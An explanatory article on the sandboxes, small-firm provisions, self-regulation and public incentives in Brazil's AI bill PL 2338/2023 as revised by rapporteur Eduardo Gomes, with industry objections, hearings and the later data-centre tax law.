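# Innovation measures in Eduardo Gomes's AI bill: sandboxes, startups and self-regulation

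## What is Gomes's AI bill, and which industry concerns was it meant to answer?

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill). Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023. Eduardo Gomes, a senator for the state of Tocantins from the Liberal Party, which opposed the federal government, rewrote much of it, and the Senate passed the new version on 10 December 2024. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where it remained in November 2026.

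Gomes was the bill's rapporteur, first in the CTIA, a temporary Senate committee on AI created in August 2023, and then on the Senate floor. A rapporteur in Brazil's Congress studies a bill and every amendment to it, and recommends which amendments to accept. The rapporteur may also offer a *substitutivo*, a full rewrite that replaces the original text if legislators vote for it. So the bill kept the number of Pacheco's original, but the debate in 2024 was mostly about Gomes's drafts.

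In February 2024 the Senate joined ten AI bills into a single process, though they did not all take the same approach. PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had already passed, had ten articles, most of them principles and guidelines. Pacheco's bill had 45 articles and grew out of a commission of jurists that worked through most of 2022 and produced a report of more than 900 pages. In *Parecer da Comissão Temporária sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Gomes (2024) described Pacheco's bill as the broadest of the set, and he made it the base of a new text that would include what it could from the others.

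### The texts and the vote

Gomes's first substitute text, from April 2024, was a preliminary draft that he released for comment. The later steps appear in the Senate's procedural record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023).

| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Gomes presents his first substitute text |
| 7 June | First formal report to the CTIA, with a new substitute; Pacheco's bill has six amendments at this point |
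| 18 June | A new report, after dozens more amendments; senators ask for time to study it and approve further hearings |
| 4 July | Gomes reads a revised text; five days later the committee puts off its decision |
| 28 November | Second revision |
| 3 December | Third revision; the committee postpones its meeting |
| 5 December | Fourth revision; the CTIA approves it |
| 10 December | The full Senate passes the substitute |

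The revisions varied widely in size. Between 3 and 5 December, for instance, Gomes added only one amendment to the list of those he accepted in full, a proposal from Senator Marcos Rogério. By the day of the floor vote, the amendments were numbered up to 244. Gomes recommended rejecting all the floor amendments that had not been withdrawn, and the Senate adopted his text with one change of wording, in article 44. Four senators voted against it, according to Senado Federal: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate sent the approved text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

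### What the bill requires

The bill regulates AI by risk. It bans uses of excessive risk, among which Gomes included social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and, with no exceptions, lethal autonomous weapons. High-risk systems stay legal but face heavier duties. Gomes's examples included software that selects applicants for schools and software that assesses who may receive public services and benefits. The bill treats everything else much more loosely, and Gomes saw no need for specific rules on spell-checkers, spam filters, antivirus programs or the computer opponent in a card game.

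A company with a high-risk system must set up internal governance and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system may affect people's rights and how to limit the harm. Companies must also report serious incidents, and the bill provides for a public database of high-risk AI. A private company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, capped at R$50 million per violation.

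Under Gomes's bill, the SIA, a national system of AI regulation and governance that joins several regulators, handles enforcement. Brazil already has agencies for fields such as banking and telecommunications, and each supervises AI in its own field. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, coordinates the system and covers sectors that have no regulator. The division matters to companies because it determines whose rules they follow, and because two regulators with overlapping powers could each make demands about the same product.

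### What companies feared

The Senate debate of 11 June 2024, held four days after the first formal report, shows industry's objections most clearly (Senado Federal, *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos*, 2024). Marcelo Almeida spoke for ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, which had followed the subject since the Chamber's ten-article bill. The bill had since grown to 74 articles in 12 chapters. By Almeida's count, 95% of it dealt with rights, duties and obligations, and 5% with innovation and development. ABES wanted a law of principles. He welcomed a regulatory sandbox, meaning a supervised trial under adapted rules, but did not think it was enough.

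Cost was the most concrete concern. Rony Vainzof, a lawyer who advised Fecomercio-SP, the São Paulo federation of commerce, cited 2021 forecasts that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion in compliance, reduce AI investment by almost 20%, and cost a small company that used high-risk AI more than €400,000. The forecasts were made well before the EU had settled its text, and he gave none for Brazil, so they are weak evidence of what PL 2338/2023 would cost. The argument that compliance is a greater burden for small firms is more persuasive, because an impact assessment needs lawyers and engineers whatever the company's size, and so takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist who was not speaking for any company, also made this point to the senators. She found the duties on high-risk systems still too complex and costly, and expected them to favour the big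 firms that could afford them.

Vainzof also argued that the text followed the European model and in places went beyond it. The version then before the Senate required companies to assess the risk of any AI system before putting it on the market. It also gave people a right to human participation in decisions by any AI system, whatever its risk. He said that EU law had no such general requirement for a preliminary assessment, and that the second rule undermined the idea of regulating by risk. In his own report as rapporteur, Gomes came close to contradicting that second rule. He explained that AI could not always be a mere aid to human decisions, since a digital camera adjusts its own settings and a device that protects an electrical grid has to act faster than any person can.

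The charge of copying Europe is only partly right. The bill's risk levels resemble the EU's, but Gomes credited the British government's work on AI regulation and an American executive order as sources for the SIA. Both leave much of the regulation to existing sector regulators. Vainzof also admired the British approach but thought the substitute was its opposite, because Britain was applying a few broad principles through laws it already had.

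Another concern was that the wording was unclear. Ana Paula Bialer, a digital-law specialist who also advised the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, pointed out that nearly all AI meets one of the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk, which was use on a large scale. Read literally, the criterion could cover a program that keeps a pharmacy from running out of a medicine, or one that answers customer complaints. Marcos Pontes, a senator on the committee, had a related concern that detailed definitions would be out of date the day after the law took effect.

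Opponents of a detailed law cite uncertainty, but uncertainty also counts against having no law. Vainzof asked what existing statutes failed to cover, and said the data protection law, the consumer code and the civil code addressed most of the harms people mentioned. Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, replied in effect that a law made only of principles is also hard to predict, because judges have to work out the details case by case. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, later made a similar point in a study of the approved text, which counted the lack of a specific AI framework as a source of legal uncertainty.

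These concerns stemmed from a fear of falling behind other countries. Almeida said that Brazil had the world's eighth-largest economy and ranked tenth in information technology, but only 33rd in AI. He blamed excessive regulation, along with taxes and a shortage of skilled workers, so by his account a less strict AI law would fix only part of the problem.

### The audit court's warning

The TCU, Brazil's federal audit court, had already given these complaints some official weight. It monitors how the government carries out its national AI strategy, and in ruling 616/2024, of 3 April 2024, it looked at the AI bills then in Congress as a possible threat to that strategy. TCU's *Riscos da regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, an infographic, lists the dangers it saw:

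- barriers for startups and smaller companies
- Brazilian products and services losing ground in foreign trade
- a monopoly or oligopoly that excessive regulation makes possible
- trouble keeping AI professionals
- definitions so generic that they catch unrelated fields and simple, unimportant systems
- less capacity to innovate, in government as well as in business

In a leaflet on the ruling, TCU (2024) also mentioned stagnation in Brazilian AI development and dependence on foreign technology. Vainzof told the Senate some of this in almost the same words two months later, and he and Almeida both cited the court.

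They relied on the ruling for slightly more than it supported. The court wanted Congress to revise the bills but did not order it to. According to the summary of the full ruling, TCU (2024), the court decided to notify those concerned, publish its findings and close the file. It ruled three weeks before Gomes presented his first draft, so it was judging the older bills, including Pacheco's. (The CTIA's chair announced the ruling's arrival on 24 April, the day Gomes presented that draft.) Gomes's text kept much of Pacheco's structure, and to that extent the warning still applied, but the court could not have taken account of anything Gomes changed.

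In his June report, Gomes described the court as warning against "excessive or premature regulation" and preferring flexible rules that could keep pace with the technology.

### How Gomes meant to balance rights and innovation

Gomes accepted the concern about competitiveness but rejected the remedy that ABES proposed. On 11 June, according to the Senado Federal transcript, he said Brazil has to run after legislation but cannot run away from development, competitiveness and global reality. He then dismissed a law made only of principles. He said such laws "are deregulation instead of regulation" and that they give companies little legal certainty, protect rights poorly and leave the state without tools against abuse, including the monopolisation of technology. He claimed to have written a "pro-innovation" bill that also guaranteed rights.

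Gomes sought to reconcile the two by making the strictness of regulation depend on risk. In the report of 18 June, he said he had revised almost all the examples of high-risk AI so that whole sectors would not fall into the stricter category. He had also cut some provisions on rights that he thought too prescriptive. He gave the innovation measures their own chapter, meant to "reward and stimulate responsible innovation", and set separate criteria for small firms as an incentive. He made other concessions outside these measures, for example on civil liability.

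Gomes also told the June debate that a country could not regulate AI while barely understanding it and investing nothing in it. Geber Ramalho, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Pernambuco, made a similar point at the same session, complaining that everyone was discussing the wall around a house and nobody was discussing the house. He wanted computing power, public data and research grants. A bill can direct the government to encourage those things, but that alone does not fund them.

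Gomes was less patient with people who wanted no law at all. At a committee hearing on 3 July (Senado Federal, *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024), he invited anyone with a convincing proposal to contribute, even to the wording. But he said some people reject the legislative process and treat the absence of regulation as a kind of regulation, or as a privilege. He compared passing the bill to a 400-metre hurdles race and said its opponents could not put all the hurdles in the last 100 metres. The committee voted five months later.

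The measures that Gomes's texts offered in answer to industry fall into four kinds:

- supervised testing in a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator authorises a time-limited trial of a new product under adapted rules
- lighter duties for small firms, meaning microenterprises, small companies and startups as Brazilian law defines them
- a legal role for self-regulation, the rules and standards that companies set and police themselves, alone or through a joint body
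- public incentives, from support for research and training to wider policies for developing AI in Brazil

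## How would the regulatory sandbox and the lighter rules for small firms work?

Brazil had regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, before it had an AI bill. *Sandboxes Regulatórios no Brasil*, by Negreiros, Medeiros and Câmara, explains that Complementary Law 182/2021, the country's startups law, already allows sector regulators to relax rules for such trials. The *Guia Referencial de Sandbox Regulatório* (2024), from the federal government's legal office, the Advocacia-Geral da União, describes a sandbox as a temporary authorisation to develop innovative products, services and business models under simpler conditions. The AI bill goes further by obliging both the ANPD and the sector regulators to offer sandboxes for AI.

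Gomes put the sandbox in articles 55 to 57 of his *Complementação de Voto*, the revision he presented on 3 December 2024. Some article numbers may have changed in the version the committee approved two days later, but the substance probably did not, because the one amendment that the Federal Senate lists as newly accepted in full, number 157, concerned the regulation of online content.

### The sandbox, step by step

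Article 55 opens the sandbox to any organisation that applies and meets the requirements, whatever its size. Regulators may also set up sandboxes on their own initiative or with private partners. If a company breaks the law, article 50 lets regulators bar it from sandboxes for up to five years.

A company applies to the ANPD or to the regulator for its sector. A bank that wants to test AI for loan decisions, for example, would apply to the banking regulator. If a sector regulator runs the trial, it must notify the ANPD, which may comment on whether the trial respects the law's purposes and principles but has no veto under Article 46.

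The bill gives few details about what a company's application must contain. The system must be innovative, and the trial must follow a specific plan and take place before the product goes on the market. Under the definition in article 4, companies must keep to criteria and limits set in advance, and the procedure should be simplified. Article 56 leaves the rules on applications and approvals to regulators.

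Article 55 also leaves the length of the trial open, allowing "a limited period" without giving a number. Article 47 of the April 2024 draft required each authorisation to state its own time limit, under a general ceiling that later rules would set. The December sandbox clauses contain no such requirement, so the revision made the scheme vaguer on this point.

During the trial, regulators may set aside "rules within their competence" for one company or a group of them. The phrase is ambiguous. It may cover only rules that the regulator itself wrote, such as a document's format or how often a company must update it, or it may also cover duties that the AI law imposes and the regulator merely enforces. The narrower reading fits the rest of the bill better, because Gomes usually said so explicitly when he wanted regulators to be able to soften a duty in the law itself. Article 25, for instance,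 lets sector regulators decide when a company may carry out a lighter impact assessment. A court could still disagree, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether a sandbox is worthwhile.

Article 56 allows regulators to restrict or halt a sandbox. They must consider fundamental rights, consumer rights and safety, but the article sets no threshold of harm and no notice period. A startup that has planned its launch around the trial therefore risks having it restricted or halted without notice.

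Participants also remain liable under existing law for any harm the experiment causes to third parties. Gomes put this rule in the bill twice, in identical words, in articles 38 and 57. Under article 37, the judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position or if the workings of the system make proof excessively difficult.

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts sandbox participants from administrative fines under that law if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. Gomes's sandbox clauses offer no such protection, although good faith is one of the factors regulators weigh when they set a penalty.

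### How "may" became "must"

The April draft was weaker because its article 46 said that regulators "may" authorise a sandbox, which left them free never to open one. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, objected to this in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), which it finished for Gomes's office on 8 May, two weeks after the draft came out. The note argues that sandboxes lower barriers to entry, help newcomers compete with established companies, and show regulators where their rules need adjusting. The institute compared the draft with the EU AI Act as it stood in May, found that Gomes's text included few of the EU's sandbox features, and drafted replacement clauses.

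| Issue | EU AI Act, May 2024 | ITS Rio's proposal | Gomes's text of 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a sandbox | At least one in each member state (art. 57) | Regulators must promote sandboxes, with at least one running | Regulators must promote and authorise sandboxes; no minimum (art. 55) |
| Resources | Enough for regulators to do the job (art. 57) | Guaranteed administrative and financial conditions | No guarantee |
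| Access for small firms | Priority; no fee, apart from exceptional costs (art. 58 on fees) | Priority | Priority; regulators may also reduce costs (art. 56) |
| Procedures | Simple and clearly explained (art. 58) | Rules on applications, funding and incentives to take part | Regulators write the rules, with a simplified procedure (arts. 4 and 56) |
| Halting a trial | Possible if health, safety or rights are at risk | Possible, with regard to rights, consumers and personal data | Possible, with regard to rights, consumers and safety (art. 56) |
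| Scientific research | Exempt even once in service, if research is the sole purpose (art. 2) | Exempt even on the market, if the purpose stays scientific | Exempt only before release (art. 1) |

Gomes adopted the duty to promote sandboxes, the power to halt them and the priority for small firms. He extended the priority to public and private scientific and technological institutions. Much of articles 55 and 56 follows ITS Rio's suggested wording almost exactly, so the institute's note was very likely the source. ITS Rio wanted regulators to consider the security and protection of the personal data involved, but the December clause omits the personal data and refers only to "security and protection".

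He did not adopt the guaranteed funding or the minimum of one working sandbox. Without them the duty is hard to enforce. The sandbox clauses set no deadline, so a regulator with no budget could keep postponing the sandbox or run a very small one. ITS Rio also cited a warning from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, that sandboxes are selective by nature because regulators have limited time and money. Priority access would help few firms if there were only a handful of places.

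The drafting changes after the 28 November revision were small and did not alter how the scheme would work. On 3 December, Gomes added the word "regulatory" to the definition of a sandbox and deleted "technological" from article 55 to keep the terms consistent.

There is little evidence of what a Brazilian AI sandbox can achieve. ITS Rio mentioned in May 2024 that the ANPD had launched one specifically for AI, which suggests that the authority did not need the bill to start. But the institute gave no results from the pilot, so its account does not show whether companies reach the market sooner or supervisors catch problems in time. ITS Rio also noted that more than 50 countries use sandboxes, but that does not show how well they work.

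### Which firms count as small, and what they get

Article 4 of the bill has thirty definitions, but none covers microenterprises, small companies or startups, so those definitions come from existing law. When the Senate voted, Complementary Law 123/2006 counted a business as a microenterprise if its gross revenue was no more than R$360,000 a year, and as a small company if its revenue was above that but no more than R$4.8 million. The startups law allowed a startup up to R$16 million in revenue in the previous year, if it was no more than ten years old and had an innovative business model, product or service. A nine-year-old AI company with revenue of R$10 million could qualify as a startup. Two years later, with the same revenue, it would no longer fit any of these definitions.

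The bill's first 61 articles run from the definitions to the public incentives, and only three of them mention small firms by name. Only the first paragraph of article 56 gives these firms something directly. It requires sector regulators to give them priority access to sandboxes, though they must still meet the same eligibility and selection criteria as everyone else. The duty to give priority doesn't apply to the ANPD, although the sentence before it covers both the ANPD and the sector regulators.

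The other clauses leave the relief to someone else:

- Article 7 tells the ANPD to set deadlines and procedures for explaining a high-risk system's decisions, including a simplified procedure, and to take the size of the company into account.
- The second paragraph of article 56 allows regulators to create ways of reducing regulatory costs for the firms and institutions that have priority in sandboxes.
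- Article 59 allows federal, state and municipal governments to support AI innovation. One of its guidelines is to finance equipment and technology that small and medium-sized companies find hard to obtain.

None of these clauses exempts small firms from the duties on high-risk systems. Some general provisions may help them more. Article 26 requires the ANPD, working with the other SIA bodies, to define when a simplified impact assessment is enough, taking into account the type of organisation. That could reduce costs for small firms, but until the ANPD writes those rules, they face the same assessment obligation as multinationals. Regulators must also consider an offender's financial situation when they set a fine.

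By December, Gomes had already eased the rules for every company by making the preliminary risk assessment optional for most systems. Rony Vainzof had criticised the requirement in June. Article 12 now treated the assessment as good practice that could count in a company's favour. Gomes cited this change when he rejected further amendments on assessments, saying he had already relaxed the rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI still have to make the preliminary assessment under article 29.

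### Research, testing and open source

Article 1 of the bill exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service, but testing in real conditions must comply with the bill. Exempt work is still subject to other laws, including those on consumer protection, personal data, the environment and copyright. A company can therefore experiment in its own laboratory without a sandbox, but has a reason to apply for one when it wants to try the system on real customers or applicants.

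The April draft exempted testing, development and research that "are not placed on the market". ITS Rio called the distinction arbitrary, because work on a system that eventually reached the market seemed to fall outside the exemption. The word "before" in the December version removes most of that doubt.

Gomes's text does not include the wider exemption ITS Rio wanted, for systems that remain purely scientific after release. If a university laboratory published a free AI tool for other researchers to study, the tool would stay exempt under the institute's wording but probably not under Gomes's, because article 4 counts even a free release as putting a system on the market. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed a similar exemption, which also covered open standards and formats unless they were high-risk. Gomes rejected it, arguing that article 1 already treated research broadly.

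Article 1 directs the SIA to write simplified regimes, with lighter duties, for "open and free standards and formats" that are not high-risk, and also for industrial research and projects in the public interest. This is an instruction to regulators, so it does not by itself exempt anyone, including open-source developers. The quoted phrase also does not obviously cover AI models that anyone can download, since it more naturally describes file formats.

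Article 30 allows no special treatment for the most powerful models. The developer of a general-purpose or generative system that carries systemic risk, which the bill defines by its potential for significant harm to fundamental rights, must meet the article's requirements even if it releases the system for free under an open-source licence. These include documenting tests and remaining risks and publishing a summary of the training data.

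### An example: software that screens CVs

A hypothetical startup with R$3 million in annual revenue has a program that reads CVs, scores the applicants and sends employers a shortlist. The program would be classed as high-risk regardless of the startup's size, because Article 14 lists the recruitment, screening, filtering and evaluation of candidates as high-risk uses. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), which analyses the approved text, also places screening and recruitment in that category.

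Article 14 excludes systems that do not influence a decision or that perform only a narrow procedural task. A tool that only converted CVs into a common layout might qualify, but a program that scores people is unlikely to. The startup could petition the sector regulator to exclude such a layout tool, attaching its preliminary assessment.

The AI law does not apply while the startup builds the program and tests it on old CVs, but the data protection law does, because CVs contain a lot of personal information.

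The startup then finds an employer willing to try the program on real job applicants for six months. This is testing in real conditions, so the AI law now applies, and the startup might want a sandbox. Recruitment has no obvious sector regulator, so the application would probably go to the ANPD. That is a problem for the startup because the duty in article 56 to give small firms priority does not name the ANPD. The startup could argue that the ANPD takes on a sector regulator's duties wherever there is no such regulator, but the clause leaves this unclear.

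If the ANPD admits the startup to the sandbox, the agency can waive some of its own rules, such as those on how to format or update paperwork. On the narrow reading of article 55, the applicants keep their rights to an explanation, to contest the result and to human review. The startup must still keep the system secure and respect people's rights. If the program unfairly filters out women during the sandbox trial, they can claim damages, and a judge may require the startup to prove it was not at fault.

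It is less clear whether the startup must finish its impact assessment before the trial. Article 25 requires the assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, so the startup could argue that it may finish it during the trial and use what it learns there. But the bill defines market release to include first making a system available to users, even free of charge, so a regulator might decide that the employer's trial already counts.

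Without a sandbox, or once the trial ends and sales begin, the startup has the full set of duties. As the developer it must:

- keep records of its governance measures and log how the system operates
- test the system's safety and take steps against discriminatory bias
- give employers enough information to interpret the scores
- complete the impact assessment before launch, share it with the regulator and keep it up to date
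- report serious incidents

The conclusions of the assessment become public, apart from trade secrets. Article 27 lets the startup combine the assessment with any impact report required under the data protection law.

The employer has its own duties, such as checking the results for discrimination and documenting how far people supervised the system. If it later uses the program for a different purpose, for example to choose which staff to dismiss, it also takes on a developer's obligations under article 18.

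## What do the texts offer through self-regulation and public incentives?

The bill sets general duties but leaves much of the detail open, so the startup with the CV program would have to decide how often to test for bias or how soon a person should review a contested rejection. Gomes's texts let companies settle some of these details through codes of conduct and joint bodies that set standards.

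### Codes of conduct and joint bodies

Article 40 of the December text allows companies to write codes of good practice for AI, alone or through an association. A code may cover internal organisation, security rules, technical standards, staff training, risk supervision and the handling of complaints from people affected by a system. It may also set obligations for one kind of use. Recruitment companies could, for instance, agree to test their programs for bias every three months. Whoever writes the code has to consider how likely and how serious the risks are, and how they could affect vulnerable groups.

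Under article 41, companies may also found a self-regulatory body. Membership is voluntary, and the body has to be a private non-profit organisation. It may:

- set technical criteria and common standards
- work out how the law's governance requirements apply in a particular field
- let members share their experience of using AI
- receive information about risks, from members or from anyone else
- set criteria for asking the ANPD or another regulator to take precautionary measures

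Members of a self-regulatory association may not exchange commercially sensitive information, because competition law still applies to them. A shared code could save a small firm the cost of writing its own. But large companies will probably have more say in what the code contains, and they could agree on standards that newcomers cannot afford.

If a company that joined a code, or helped write one, later breaks the law, regulators may treat its participation as a sign of good faith, and they take it into account when they set penalties. The bill sets no fixed reduction, so a company facing a fine of up to R$50 million cannot know in advance how much its participation would lower the amount.

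Industry codes add to the law's requirements. BrazilCham, a Brazilian-American chamber of commerce, describes them as a way of creating additional governance rules. A company that fully follows its industry's code still has to carry out the impact assessment for a high-risk system, obey the regulators' binding rules and compensate people it harms.

Accounts differ on whether self-regulatory bodies belong to the SIA, the system of regulators that enforces the law. On the day of the Senate vote, the news site Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the SIA would consist of state bodies, self-regulation entities and specialists. Five days earlier, Gomes had rejected an amendment to give employers' confederations a place in it. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), he said the system existed to coordinate public bodies,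 not to represent different sectors. His description fits article 41 better, since a self-regulatory body can ask a regulator to act but cannot itself fine a company or take a product off the market.

### The hearing of September 2024

The CTIA held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice on 4 September 2024, but the speakers spent most of their time on other parts of the bill. The choice of speakers may explain this. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024) reproduces Senator Marcos Pontes's June request for five hearings, each with its own theme and guests. None of the five people he had listed for self-regulation spoke in September. Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio, who did speak, had been listed for innovation incentives. The panel included no rights group or trade union.

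Only two speakers said much about self-regulation. Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data-policy organisation, wanted codes of good practice to be clearly defined in the bill and to count in a company's favour. He spoke in English, and the transcript, Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), contains only a rough interpretation, in which codes should be treated as acts of "goodwill" and of enforcement. If he meant that regulators should take codes as evidence of good faith, Pacheco's original 2023 bill already provided for that.

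Christina Aires, a lawyer for the national confederation of industry (CNI), asked for "regulated self-regulation", in which companies bring new technical questions to the regulator, the regulator raises its concerns, and the two sides adjust the rules case by case. She argued that a statute could not keep up with a technology whose uses sometimes change weekly. She wanted the bill to mention regulated self-regulation more explicitly and specify when it would apply. Article 41 describes what a self-regulatory body may do, but it does not set up the regular exchange with regulators that she had in mind.

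Courtney Lang spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association based in Washington. She wanted the committee to delete the separate articles on individual rights and address those rights through companies' duties on high-risk systems. She also asked for a narrower definition of high risk and suggested a six-month public consultation on the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list. For general-purpose AI, she preferred placing duties on the most advanced models rather than on every system built with them.

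Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer who teaches at the Vitória law school, argued that Brazil had in places imported Europe's obligations without its exceptions, such as those for systems still in testing and for open-source software. He also objected to the compulsory preliminary risk assessment, which he said European law did not expressly require. Under the July text, both the developer of a system and the company using it had to carry out this assessment and keep the record for five years. Prado said that nearly all software would soon contain some AI, so a company would need a department just for this paperwork. He asked for looser copyright limits on training data and the removal of the term "explainability", which appeared three times in the text without a definition.

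The bill's text of 4 July already covered codes of conduct and self-regulation, according to IAB, the institute of Brazilian lawyers. Neither is among the main improvements that Gomes read out on 5 December. The clearer changes after July concern the speakers' other requests.

| Request in September | Who made it | Gomes's December text |
|---|---|---|
| End the compulsory preliminary assessment | Prado | Good practice for most systems (art. 12) |
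| Exempt development and testing before release | Prado and Aires | Exempt, except for tests in real conditions (art. 1) |
| Let specialised regulators lead in their sectors | Aires | The ANPD steps in only where a sector has no regulator (art. 47) |
| Make the list of high-risk uses exhaustive | Aires | List stays open, but regulators must justify additions (art. 16) |
| Delete the separate articles on rights | Lang | Rights stay, with changes to article 6 |
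| Keep the conclusions of impact assessments private | Prado | Conclusions stay public, apart from trade secrets |

The hearing should not get credit for these changes, since Rony Vainzof had already complained about the preliminary assessment in June and Gomes linked several of the changes to senators' amendments. Gomes refused an exhaustive list, arguing that it would leave the rules static and give an unfair advantage to any sector that used equally risky AI but was not on it.

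### Would companies be judging themselves?

Danielly, a member of the public from Rondônia, sent the hearing a question about how the bill would ensure that self-regulation effectively guaranteed ethics and responsibility. The concern is understandable because companies that write their own code have an interest in a weak one, and under article 40 even a weak code might earn them some credit with regulators.

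Aires replied that self-regulation would bring the regulator much closer to how companies actually use AI, which might help officials combat abuses better than an inflexible law would. Reisman added that industry and government could identify and verify good practices together, and mentioned American successes without naming one.

Aires's reply is reasonable for the arrangement she proposed, in which the regulator takes part throughout. It is weaker as a defence of article 41, which creates a private body without including a regulator in it. Gomes's text provides a better safeguard by making the credit discretionary. Regulators keep all their powers over a company that joins, and they can give little weight to a lenient code. They would need enough staff and expertise to tell a strict code from a lenient one.

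### What the public incentives amount to

Lemos compared the bill to a football team made up entirely of defenders. In his view, it dealt with risk but left out preparing people for work with AI and making Brazilian industry competitive. He said Brazil had copied Europe's rules on risk but not the investments and agencies that went with them.

The December text contains incentives, mostly in articles 58 to 61. They differ a good deal in legal force, and none comes with funding.

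| Area | What the text provides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Investment aimed at technological autonomy (art. 59) | Permission |
| Brazilian-developed systems | Public-private partnerships, preferably in national technology centres (art. 59) | Permission, with a preference |
| Computing | Finance for equipment that smaller companies find hard to obtain (art. 59) | Permission |
| Sustainable data centres | Encouragement for high-capacity centres that serve research and development (art. 59) | Permission |
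| Training | Guidelines that promote continuing training for workers (art. 58) | Duty to write guidelines |
| Energy use | Priority for AI that saves energy and natural resources (art. 60) | Duty, without targets |
| Environmental certification | Research and support for certification programmes (art. 61) | Duty, without a deadline |

**Research and Brazilian systems.** Article 59 mostly permits what governments can already do. Brazil has had an Innovation Law since 2004, and Aires wanted the AI bill to include its support measures, along with lighter regulation for the universities, research centres and companies it supports. The larger sums are in the Brazilian AI Plan, which the federal government announced in July 2024 with about R$23 billion over several years. Lemos wanted the bill to follow from that plan, and thought the two read as if people in different countries had written them.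 His example was health care, where the plan promotes AI and the bill classes many uses as high-risk. They conflict less than he suggested, because a government can pay for a diagnostic system and still require its developer to test it. But a hospital that receives a grant for such a system would have to spend part of it on compliance.

**Public procurement.** Lemos proposed that Brazil join other countries to buy the inputs for training AI models, as it had done with vaccines. A group of governments could negotiate better terms than one alone. Neither the July text nor the changes Gomes presented on 5 December included such a scheme. The bill regulates how public bodies adopt high-risk AI, but those rules do not guarantee Brazilian developers any sales.

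The most definite benefit is access to data. The copyright chapter lets research institutions, libraries, museums and archives mine protected works for AI research if they have lawful access, have no commercial purpose and meet other conditions. This is a legal right, so it needs no budget. It does little for a startup that wants to sell its product, and Prado had asked for much broader access.

Gomes added continuing training to the bill when he partly accepted an amendment by Senator Fabiano Contarato. The regulators must write the guidelines with the labour ministry, but the bill doesn't require anyone to provide courses. Gomes rejected three other amendments on worker protection, explaining that the text offered minimum guarantees and only guided public policy so that the executive could develop the subject.

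Lemos saw a chance for Brazil to grow rich by powering the world's data centres. He told senators that 93.1% of the country's energy was clean and that no other country came close. That figure covers only electricity, and Norway and Iceland do at least as well. His commercial argument still holds, but article 60 does not address it. The article directs public and private bodies to prefer efficient AI, without setting an efficiency threshold or a way to check compliance.

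### Was the bill "almost silent" on innovation?

ITS Rio had made the same complaint about the April 2024 draft in a note to Gomes's office, writing that it contained almost nothing on promoting innovation and left the executive with most of the responsibility for developing AI. The institute wanted to rebuild the bill around competitiveness, risk control and innovation. It also counted more than 20 obligations that applied even to systems outside the high-risk category.

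The institute's economic argument was that rules without incentives could concentrate the market, because a startup that struggles with the cost of compliance may find it easier to sell itself to a large company. It cited an estimate from the EU's own impact study that compliance for high-risk AI would take 4% to 5% of the available investment, though the argument does not depend on the exact percentage.

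By December the first half of the complaint was out of date, because the text the Senate approved covers research, equipment, data centres and training, and obliges regulators to promote sandboxes. The second half still applied, because Article 59 leaves governments to decide whether to act and how much to spend. ITS Rio had made a more concrete suggestion for workers, to retrain them through existing Brazilian institutions, including Embrapa, the public agricultural research company, and the Sistema S, a network of training and social services linked to employers' federations. Guidelines on training could lead to that but do not require it.

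### Why tax relief for data centres has its own law

Article 59 encourages data centres without cutting taxes, partly because a general AI bill was poorly suited to doing so. Brazil's constitution requires a tax exemption to come from a specific law that deals only with that exemption or with the tax concerned, and fiscal rules also limit new tax breaks.

Gomes rejected amendment 155, which would have created duty-free zones for AI data centres, because equipment imported without tax could discourage Brazilian manufacturers.

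In September 2025, the federal government instead used a provisional measure to create a special tax regime called Redata. A provisional measure takes effect at once but lapses if Congress does not approve it in time, and this one lapsed on 25 February 2026. The Chamber had passed a replacement, PL 278/2026, the day before, but the Senate did not vote on it for six months. In March, while that bill waited in the Senate, Brasscom's *Entidades Multissetorial defendem ajuste para viabilizar o Redata no PLP 77/2026* (2026) asked deputies to restore Redata through a separate fiscal bill.

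The Senate approved PL 278/2026 on 1 September 2026, and President Lula signed it two weeks later (Neves, 2026, *Lula sanciona incentivo que pode levar a corrida bilionária por data centers*). Now Law 15.504 of 2026, it suspends federal taxes on data-centre equipment for five years. According to Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026), companies must give something in return and face penalties if they do not comply.

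The law firm BMA set out the conditions in the final text, before the president signed it. According to BMA's *Redata* (2026), a data centre that wants the tax relief must:

- offer at least 10% of the capacity it installs under the scheme to the Brazilian market
- invest 2% of the value of the equipment it buys under the scheme in Brazilian research and innovation
- get all its electricity from renewable or low-emission sources
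- use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour
- meet further sustainability criteria that regulations will define

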